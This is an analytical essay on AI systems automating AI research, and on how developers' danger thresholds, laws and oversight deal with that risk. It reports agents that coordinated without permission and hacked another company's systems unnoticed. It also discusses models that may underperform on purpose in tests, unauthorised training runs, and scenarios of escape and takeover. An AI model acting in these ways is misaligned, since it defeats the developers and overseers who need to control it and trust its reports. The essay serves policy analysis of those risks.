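For weak oversight to lead to catastrophe, a model must also either have harmful aims or be willing to do harm during an ordinary task, and it must be able to act where people cannot easily stop it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated with one another without permission and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI did not know about it at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report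 on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most caused no known real-world harm.

These incidents are good evidence that agents sometimes do things nobody asked for and that developers can be slow to notice. They are much weaker evidence for the last step, in which Chan and colleagues imagine more capable systems that keep running outside their operators' hardware and form networks that people struggle to contain. To do that, a system would have to obtain computers, keep them running and survive a determined effort to remove it. If it could, going back to an older model would no longer solve the problem.

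### How misalignment could pass from model to model

A flawed model can do lasting damage if it helps train its successor. It might deliberately slant the training data, or unintentionally cause harm by grading the new model's answers against its own slightly wrong standards.

Small risks of losing a trait add up over many generations of AI systems. If each generation has a 99 percent chance of passing on a trait that developers want to keep, such as honesty about mistakes, the trait has about a 61 percent chance (0.99^50) of surviving 50 generations. For ten such traits at independent risk, the chance that all ten survive is less than 1 percent.

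That calculation assumes that nobody repairs anything. Suppose instead that whenever a model lacks the trait, people notice and restore it in the next model with probability c. If P is the chance that the current model has the trait, then the chance that its successor has it is

0.99·P + c·(1 − P)

Without correction, P falls towards zero. With correction, it settles at c / (c + 0.01).

| Chance of restoring a lost trait in each generation | Trait present after 10 generations | After 50 | After 200 |
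|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 10 percent | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 50 percent | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 50 percent for 25 generations, then none | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

Even poor correction helps a great deal, as long as it continues. If people restore a lost trait only one time in ten, the trait is still more likely than not to be present after any number of generations. But if good correction stops after 25 generations, the result after 200 is almost as bad as with no correction at all.

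People might stop correcting errors because models learn to pass the tests without having the trait, or because the company has handed the testing over to the models. In that case, a model that has lost the trait might be choosing the test for it. The argument from inheritance therefore depends more on whether people can still find and fix errors than on how often errors occur.

Nobody has measured the 0.99, and it may not stay constant. Better methods could raise it, while a new way of training could lower it sharply in a single generation. The errors might also be obvious, since one large drop in a model's honesty is easier to catch than 50 slight ones.

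The length of a generation also affects the risk. Fifty generations take more than 12 years at three months each, but less than a year at a week each. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies this generation time as a neglected influence on how explosive AI progress could be. Longer generations would also give people more time to examine and test what they have built, so training delays may improve safety even though they frustrate companies.

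### How dangerous abilities could arrive before defences

People who want to do harm could cause some disasters with the help of a capable AI model, even if the model isn't misaligned. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads on its own, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

Suppose that at today's pace experts can see a dangerous biological ability coming three years ahead, and that building defences against it takes one year, which leaves two years to spare. If AI progress becomes ten times as fast but factories and clinics do not, the warning shrinks to less than four months. The defences would still take a year to build, so they would arrive more than eight months late.

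Attack and defence are more evenly matched in computer security, because AI can speed up both finding a flaw and fixing it. But somebody still has to install the fix, and an organisation that takes weeks to approve an update will be exposed in the meantime. The risk also depends on the order in which abilities arrive. A company might develop a model that is very good at biology before or after it has reliable safeguards against misuse.

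The main assumption here is that attackers get access to the new abilities before the defences are ready. Companies could prevent this by keeping their best models to themselves. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that could speed up AI research private, and a fifth expected public release. Private use would save scarce computing power and avoid helping rivals. A startup founder disagreed, arguing that companies must show revenue growth to raise the additional $20 billion they need every year.

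But keeping powerful models secret would create a different danger, because a few people would have abilities that nobody else could match or even see.

### How a lead could become unchecked power

Suppose two companies progress at today's pace and one is three months ahead. The leader automates its research and speeds up tenfold. Three months later, the rival reaches the same point and speeds up as well. By then, the leader has made another 30 months of progress at today's rate. The rival is still three months behind on the calendar, but the gap in ability has grown from three months of today's progress to 30.

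Chan and colleagues argue that the usual checks between states, within governments and inside companies work only while nobody can think and act far more effectively than everyone else. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, perhaps through cyberattacks. Officials or executives with secret access to a frontier system could use it to manipulate key decision-makers. Over a longer period, automation could remove the need for soldiers, officials and clerks, whose ability to refuse to cooperate has so far been a safeguard against anyone seizing power.

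For this to happen, the leader must turn better AI into power before others catch up. In the example, each new ability is exclusive for only three months. That may be enough time for an attack on computer networks, but it is very little time to build weapons or factories. Published models would help limit any lead. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about four months. If progress were ten times faster, though, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's rate. Outsiders also can't know how far downloadable models would trail a company's unreleased ones.

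Some of the harm could occur even if no one gains a lead. A government that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may threaten or attack first, even if that belief is mistaken.

### What AI researchers think of the danger

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty described automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Their main reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that society would adapt too slowly. Field and colleagues also list power concentration among the most frequent concerns, but it came up in only six interviews.

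The seven researchers who worked at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating research through steady improvement. The nine academics were more divided, and several thought large obstacles remained, such as teaching AI to recognise an idea that changes the field. Researchers who had left the companies had mixed views. The groups differed more in how often they discussed the subject. All seven company researchers said they discussed it regularly, with encouragement from their superiors, whereas one academic said that raising it carried a risk of being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

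There are decent reasons to discount both groups' views. People at the companies have seen earlier objections proved wrong, and they see new models first. But believers are more likely to join such companies, and the companies gain from impressing investors. Academics have seen decades of failed promises about AI, but they work in a culture that rewards criticism and may have punished them for taking the idea seriously. A professor in China said that people there considered an intelligence explosion years away and that companies cared more about making money from applications.

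Sixteen of the 25 interviewees gave technical reasons for doubting explosive growth, but at least 11 of those 16 must also have ranked automated research among the most serious risks. Only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalised to all AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some because they had written about self-improvement, and found ten of the 25 through referrals and personal contacts, including some from a training programme in AI safety. One person developed the categories for the answers, and an AI model sorted some of the responses. The interviews also took place before most of the progress of 2026, which could have changed minds on either side.

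### Can AI speed up safety research as well?

If AI speeds up all research, it should also speed up research on how to control AI, which may be the best reply to the worry about oversight. Anthropic tested this idea in its April 2026 experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

The researchers scored each method by the share of a performance gap it recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means the strong model reaches its full ability. For example, if the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right and the strong model could get 80 percent, a method that brings the strong model to 70 percent recovers half the gap and scores 0.5.

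According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the company's researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five more days, sharing their findings, and recovered 97 percent. The copies' work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The comparison favors the agents, because two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. But a company can buy more agent hours far more easily than it can hire more alignment researchers, so the low price is also an important result.

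The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain then vanished when Anthropic tried the method in production. An online summary, *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, puts the improvement on a production version of Claude Sonnet at half a point, which was not statistically significant. The strong model in the original experiment had only about four billion weights. With 800 hours to experiment and a score for each attempt, the agents may have found a method that suited those particular small models.

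Anthropic acknowledges that the problem was unusual, because most alignment research has no score that a computer can calculate. AI systems also do worse at other kinds of research that lack such a score.

A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), had better results. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round a model's rules. Their best methods significantly reduced the problems, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, which is progress on the earlier failure to transfer. Giving the agents ideas from human researchers as a starting point did not help. But people already knew how to test for all ten problems, and the flaws most likely to survive many generations are those for which nobody has a test.

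Combining evidence is also difficult. Suppose three checks would each miss a dangerous flaw 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only once in a thousand cases. If they share a blind spot, they could all miss it once in ten. An agent that assumed independence in that case would understate the danger a hundredfold, even without intending to deceive anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes testing agents for this kind of mistake. It also proposes having agents continue from the records of finished research projects, so that people can compare the results with what human researchers did.

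Safety research would also have to speed up enough to keep pace with capability research. If AI made capability research ten times as fast and safety research only three times as fast, safety research would still fall further behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the same concern about a company's deliberations and society's ability to respond. A company could choose to give more of its agents and chips to safety, so the outcome depends partly on its priorities. Current evidence supports using AI on well-defined safety problems, but not counting on it to solve the rest in time.

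### Slow institutions and gradual change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against treating AI as an exceptional danger. They argue that an invention changes the world only as people turn it into products, organisations adopt those products and people change how they work, which usually takes decades. Hospitals, banks and power companies are slow to hand important decisions to new systems, with good reason. On this view, a laboratory could have a remarkable model long before that model had much effect on the world.

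Chan and colleagues accept part of this. They write that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. AI might also become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society longer to respond.

Slow institutions protect well against harms that need their cooperation. They do much less against a hacker or an escaped agent, since neither has to wait for approval, and they also delay defences such as vaccines. AI companies themselves can adopt AI quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, in which the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Oversight and inheritance are problems inside the companies,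 so slow adoption elsewhere does not prevent them.

Some also argue that change will be gradual enough for people to notice and fix problems as they arise. One researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that self-improvement is already happening, and that people wrongly talk as if it will suddenly start working one day. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect a cascade of breakthroughs rather than one leap, according to Mentat's *DeepMind argues against the singularity*.

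If they are right, defenders have more time and a leader gains less from its lead. The other dangers depend less on speed. Human review can become a formality over several years through a series of convenient decisions. If each generation passes a trait on to the next with probability 0.99 and nobody corrects the failures, the trait is as likely to disappear over 50 slow generations as over 50 fast ones. Slow change gives people more chances to make corrections, but they still have to know what to look for.

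Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and turn out safe, but he no longer finds this reassuring. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes his September 2026 warning of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which also covers many people who disagree, reports that by November he thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months. Because he is a respected gradualist, his change of mind is a reason to look at his arguments, though it is not itself evidence that takeover is near.

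### The benefits, and the cost of waiting

Faster AI research could bring forward medical cures and other advances by years or decades, so slowing it down could also lead to deaths. Suppose a one-year delay led to the deaths of ten million people whom new treatments could have saved. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by 0.125 percentage points would save the same number on average. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than that, even without counting future generations.

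This makes the delay look easy to justify, but only if it reduces the risk. If a careful company waits while a careless one catches up, people lose the treatments and the danger may increase. But the delay could do far more good than harm if the careful company uses the year to find a flaw that every later model would have inherited. Estimates of the benefits can't resolve this disagreement, which is about what people would do with the extra time.

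Slower research would also still deliver most of the benefits, as Chan and colleagues observe, while a permanent loss of control could prevent them altogether. This is a good reason for caution where the danger is real, but a weak reason to stop research over a remote possibility.

### Is there a special point?

The broadest objection is that RSI marks no special point. Programmers have used computers to build better computers for decades, so a tool that speeds up its own development is not new. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise this continuity with earlier technology. They also argue that people should watch power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that they can limit how much of it they give to AI systems, however intelligent those systems become.

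Much of this is right. A model that can help design a virus is equally dangerous whether people or AI systems built it. Even the researchers most worried about automated research often described it as an amplifier, and one told Field and colleagues that "it just speeds up other threat models". Restricting access to dangerous biological knowledge might do more to prevent an engineered pandemic than watching for self-improvement.

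Two dangers come specifically from AI building AI. A model that helps build its successor can pass on its flaws, and people who no longer do the work can lose the expertise to catch them. Both dangers grow gradually as AI takes over more of the research, so they may have no clear starting point. Similarly, driving gets more dangerous as speed increases, and governments still have to choose a speed limit even though no particular speed marks the start of the danger.

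## Choosing where the danger line lies and what crossing it triggers

A danger threshold for automated AI research is useful only if people can measure whether it has been crossed and crossing it has consequences. People still disagree about what to measure. Companies and researchers have proposed thresholds based on what a model can do, how fast AI is progressing, and how much people still control.

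### Ability, progress or control

A model crosses an ability line when it could do a researcher's job, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Developers can test for this before they rely on the model, so an ability line can give the earliest warning. But the tests work best on tasks with checkable answers, and a model may do worse on purpose when it detects a test. Ability lines are also easy to redefine, because phrases such as "as good as a researcher" have no agreed score.

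A company crosses a progress line when its AI improves at some multiple of an earlier pace. This measures the acceleration itself, so a model that only does well in tests can't trigger it. But the warning comes late, because it takes time to tell a lasting acceleration from a brief one. The company also has to choose a baseline and decide how much of the increase came from AI rather than from extra chips or staff, and each choice can affect whether the line counts as crossed.

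A control line depends on what people still do and understand. In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. A company could measure what share of AI-written changes its staff check, or how long they take to notice an unauthorised training run. These figures would give warning even if progress stayed slow, but they would not show whether an approval was only a formality.

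Clymer and colleagues propose measuring dependence instead. By their definition, AI agents automate most of a company's research once losing the agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. If halving the staff would halve output, a company crosses this line when AI makes its staff more than twice as productive. Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic in mid-2026, about 2.5 times, would put it over the line, while Greenblatt's estimate for April, about 1.55 times, falls short. Even with a precise definition, estimates this far apart leave it unclear whether Anthropic has crossed the line.

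### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI combines ability with speed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research and development, which OpenAI would recognise by either of two signs:

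- a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls the leading indicator;
- a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this the lagging indicator.

The lagging indicator can confirm a crossing only very late. If "several months" means three, the company will have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace by then. Any useful warning has to come from the leading indicator, which OpenAI does not define further. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, points out that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks. It argues that OpenAI should give the public a criterion for distinguishing such AI from a superhuman researcher.

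At the High level, OpenAI requires only strong security, mainly to prevent theft of the model. At the Critical level, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. There is no intermediate requirement, although the High level for cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

OpenAI introduced this category in April 2025, separating self-improvement from a broader category called "Model Autonomy" because rapid, hard-to-track acceleration was a risk of its own. In August 2026 the company announced that it would revise the framework, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still assesses models against the High level.

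GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI's High tier for AI self-improvement, but its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). OpenAI describes Astra as the first such model it is "deploying externally" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026), so a model used only inside the company could have reached High earlier.

No OpenAI model is known to have reached Critical for self-improvement, but Astra has reached Critical for cybersecurity, and the company's response is the best available guide to what the halt would mean. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have Critical abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what followed. The largest planned training run stayed on hold, many Astra workloads stopped until engineers could move them to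 more secure systems, and automated monitors began checking all of Astra's tool use. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, staff are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

The slowdown also included the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's newest models, but the company carried out smaller-scale training while the largest run was on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and set out safeguards for release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated two days later, less than four weeks after the first finding. The Critical rating did delay OpenAI's work, but the company itself decided which safeguards would be enough to end the halt. A Critical rating for self-improvement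 could similarly mean a partial pause of some weeks.

### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has one threshold for automated AI research and two ways to cross it. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which all of these must hold:

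1. AI capabilities overall are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research.
2. It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

In Anthropic's example, compute grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that rate means making two years' gains in one, or 81 times. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of software progress at the old pace. A company relying on AI for all of the extra speed would therefore need to triple the pace of its software research to reach the line.

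Anthropic has redrawn this threshold repeatedly. It introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024, then split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI development. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy with one that has no level for entry-level work.

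Anthropic then made two smaller changes. In April, it specified that "double" referred to AI progress, not researchers' productivity, which can double with much less effect. In July, it excluded the case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. It reasoned that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. This is reasonable if the danger is speed, but people could also lose oversight of automated research in this case, since AI would be doing much of the work.

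A separate threshold partly fills the gap. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic expects this to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where they could manipulate the training of their successors. Of the company lines described here, this one comes closest to a control line because it depends on access and reliance as well as skill.

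Anthropic has changed what crossing the line triggers more than it has changed the line itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for problems, to run ambitious security projects, and to publish its findings for outside review. It promises to delay development only in certain circumstances that depend on its rivals, such as when it has a clear lead over them. The stricter standard, which calls for a strong argument that even top-tier states and malicious insiders could not use the models to cause catastrophe, is now a recommendation to the industry.

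Whether Anthropic has crossed the line is a close question. Anthropic found no such acceleration when it assessed Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 in June. METR later estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled by October, probably mostly because of AI. That estimate puts the company right at the line for the first condition and appears to satisfy the second. The third condition is a forecast, so well-informed people could accept METR's estimate and still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the line.

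### Google DeepMind's two research levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. DeepMind has separate sets of levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies.

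Version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2025, has two levels for research. DeepMind reaches the acceleration level when AI has substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. A model reaches the automation level when it could do all the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. DeepMind already required safety reviews before public release, and this version extended them to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities.

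### One model under three policies

In a hypothetical case, a model does 90 percent of a company's research work while people still choose the directions. AI progress is 2.5 times as fast as before, AI seems to be the main cause, and the pace is still rising. For simplicity, all three companies use the same baseline in this example.

None of the three policies would automatically stop the work. Under OpenAI's policy, the model would be at High but not at Critical, because it isn't a superhuman researcher and a 2.5-fold speed-up is half of what Critical requires. OpenAI would have to guard the model against theft but could continue development. Anthropic would have crossed the only research threshold in its policy. It would have to publish a risk analysis, within 30 days if the model was for internal use, but would have to delay development only if the conditions about its rivals applied.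 DeepMind would have reached its acceleration level and would have to review the risks before large-scale internal use.

Changing the details changes the pattern of verdicts:

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does 90 percent of research, and progress is 2.5 times as fast and rising | High | Crossed | Acceleration level |
| AI matches every researcher at equal cost, but a chip shortage limits progress to 1.5 times the old pace | High, perhaps Critical | Crossed | Automation level |
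| AI doubles the pace of research, but other factors cancel the gain | Probably High | Not crossed | Neither level |

The second row is uncertain because OpenAI's description of Critical doesn't match its definition. The company describes Critical as fully automated research, which this model could do, but defines it by a superhuman agent or a fivefold speed-up, neither of which applies. OpenAI could defend classifying the model either way, but a Critical classification would require a halt.

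If staff in the first situation stopped reading the AI's work because there was too much of it, none of the verdicts in the table would change. None of the thresholds for automated research depends on whether people read the work. Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage would probably apply, though, and DeepMind has levels for misalignment.

### What should happen at the line

Clymer and colleagues drew up a minimum list of precautions after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Its authors include researchers from Shanghai AI Lab and from Tsinghua and Fudan universities as well as Western organisations, so the list is some evidence of what experts in rival countries can agree on. They attach two precautions to the point at which AI automates most of a company's research:

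1. Developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and made safe, and should not rely on AI to assess the safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it.
2. They should be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

The other two are for a later point, at which AI could improve itself to catastrophic abilities within about a year, with only a handful of people of ordinary technical skill helping:

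3. Developers should quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally.
4. They should have security strong enough to stop both well-funded attackers and the AI systems themselves from taking the software.

The catastrophic abilities they have in mind could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They acknowledge that AI may never reach this second point, since improvement through software alone may be slow or expensive.

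The precaution about computing power is harder to carry out than it looks. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI's hardware could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Just 0.1% of that is 20,000, and a discrepancy that small could easily pass for ordinary waste. Before its agents' unnoticed break-in of July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover all training and use with tools. The monitoring it has since introduced is close to what the list calls for.

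Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most of these practices take more than two years to prepare. They describe their two thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", which is sensible because a company that started building defences against top-level state hackers only when its AI crossed a threshold would finish long afterwards.

Chan and colleagues propose in the Cambridge paper that AI companies have reporting duties and resident inspectors. The American nuclear regulator already stations inspectors at power plants, where they can look at equipment and talk to staff without waiting for the company's account. An inspector at an AI company could check how much of the research people still review, which no test of a model can reveal. Governments would have to find inspectors who understand the work and keep the company's secrets from its rivals. They would also need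 the power to act on a bad report, or the company would decide how to respond.

### What the law requires

The best-known laws on frontier models, those of California and the European Union, set no limit on automated AI research. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also called SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must define thresholds for judging whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", according to the text quoted by METR. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developers' control, but it does not name automated research.

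The law can still make a company's own line binding if the company includes it in the framework it publishes to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to explain how it meets the new laws, has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but none for self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says that the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. The promise to halt at Critical self-improvement may well be one of these practices, in which case OpenAI could break that promise legally.

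A recital to the EU's AI Act mentions the risk of models "training other models", but recitals explain a law and do not create duties. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, includes the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when they look for risks. Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers, with at least one that the model has not reached, so that a further warning level remains, although companies still choose where to put the tiers.

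In November 2026, a group of California nonprofits went much further, asking a court to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes. Their complaint is against five groups of developers. If they won, the ban would be a control line with legal force, but a judge would have to decide what "autonomously" means when a person signs off on work that nobody has read.

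### Who decides that a model has crossed

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends a rating and the company's leaders accept or reject it, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. At both companies, the people who would have to slow down also decide whether they must. The Michael Dukakis Institute says that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company's "Critical" level matches any other developer's, and proposes a public registry of systems that have crossed important thresholds.

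The companies' defenders can point to cases where a company rated its own model against its interests. OpenAI rated its flagship model Critical for cybersecurity, even though doing so delayed research. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, gave the company credit for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for self-improvement. The second admission is weaker evidence of honesty than the first because it placed little extra burden on OpenAI. A High rating for self-improvement requires little beyond the security that the model's cybersecurity rating already called for.

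Vague terms also make it hard to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. After the July break-in, experts disagreed about whether OpenAI's models had already reached Critical for cybersecurity, as Fortune reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). One suggested that Critical might require more severe flaws, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied in effect that if an escape and an attack on another company did not count, OpenAI should explain what would.

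Outside checks have improved, but they still mostly do not cover the self-improvement threshold. The May critique found that self-improvement was the only risk category in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 assessment with no outside evaluator. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company let four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, work on its premises in November. They assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which is important work but different from deciding whether a model has reached Critical. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly allow this, and it is reasonable for a flaw that a company can repair, but it makes less sense for a finding that research is moving too fast.

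Anthropic has stricter rules on who may review its reports. Reviewers can have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish criticisms that leave out confidential details. But a review is compulsory only when Anthropic has concluded that a model crossed the research threshold and has removed important information from the public report. If it wrongly concludes that a model did not cross the threshold, no review is required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can still request one, so an outside check on that mistake depends mainly on whether the trust is willing to ask.

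### Models that nobody releases

Recursive self-improvement would start in a company's own research, and rules for releasing models don't cover models kept for that use. When Clymer and colleagues were writing, the American and British testing institutes assessed models only before public release, and neither could track which models companies used internally.

Company policies have begun to cover models that are still in development or used only internally. OpenAI's Critical level applies during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Anthropic's regular risk reports include any internal model that the company has determined, by the time of publication, is being used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.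 California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to send summaries to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months.

These deadlines are based on today's pace of progress. If progress became ten times as fast, a company could make ten months of today's progress in the 30 days before its analysis was due, and two and a half years' worth between quarterly summaries. The analysis would describe a model the company had already replaced several times. To be useful at that speed, a deadline would have to depend on progress, for example by requiring a new report whenever a model's score on a broad index rose by a set amount.

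### A fixed line and a gradual change

A single threshold works poorly when ability rises a little with each model, because no release looks like the moment to stop and the company can always argue that the new model is barely different from the last. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter requirements. Its old level for entry-level research was one of these. OpenAI has an earlier level, called High, but reaching it triggers so little that it serves more as an announcement than as a first step towards a halt.

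Several lines with rising requirements would suit gradual change better than a single line. A company might have to give outsiders access when AI does half of its research, show that people can still detect sabotage when AI does 90 percent, and get permission before letting AI set the direction of the work. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but the company would have to build safeguards in stages and would find it harder to treat each step as too small to matter.

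The effect of a threshold also depends on whether a company must act only once it is confident that the line has been crossed, or whenever it cannot rule that out. Both companies have sometimes acted before they were sure. OpenAI began to restrict Astra once it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities, and Anthropic wrote a sabotage report for Opus 4.6 although it believed that the model was below its threshold. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress is between 1.3 and 3 times its old pace. If the threshold were a doubling, that estimate would require action now under the cautious rule but not under the permissive one. With uncertainty of that relative size, the cautious rule would take effect at a central estimate of about 1.3 times the old pace, and the permissive rule only at about 3.1. The cautious rule would produce more false alarms, so it works better with responses that a company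 can repeat without much disruption, such as extra monitoring and outside review, than with a full halt.

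## Predicting how a rival reacts to a public announcement

When a company reports that a model has crossed one of its thresholds, competitors may learn more from the report than the public does, because they know roughly what it takes to build such a model. A report the company meant as a call for caution could therefore cause rival acceleration, in which a competitor brings forward or expands its own research because of what it has learned about another developer.

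### What rivals learn from four kinds of statement

A public signal is any public statement or act from which rivals infer a developer's progress or intentions. Statements about recursive self-improvement (RSI) usually contain a goal with a target date, a measure of progress, a warning of danger or a conditional offer to slow down.

OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028. Rivals can't verify the result before that date, and perhaps not even then, since OpenAI wrote its own definition of the "research intern" it announced in September. They can check whether the company is hiring and buying chips as if it were serious about the goal. The announcement is weak evidence of progress, because a company can name an ambitious date whether it is ahead or behind, but it is better evidence of intent, because missing a public deadline is embarrassing. On risk, rivals can infer at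 most that the company finds the danger acceptable.

Outsiders can't easily audit a progress figure such as Anthropic's eightfold growth in code per engineer, but a rival can compare it with its own figure and test the company's released models. The comparison can mislead even when the figure is accurate. A rival whose engineers merge three times as much code as before may conclude that it is far behind, when the leader's models just write longer code. The figure is weak evidence of intent, since a company might publish it to impress customers, and it is relevant to risk only as a clue to how much time is left.

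Outsiders can sometimes confirm a warning of danger. If a developer reports that its model has found a security flaw, for example, the software's maintainers can look for it. Outsiders have no similar way to check a warning that recursive self-improvement may be near. Both warnings suggest that the developer has made progress, because developers usually discover a dangerous ability by building a model that has it. It is harder to tell whether a warning is sincere or a clever advertisement, since both can use the same words.

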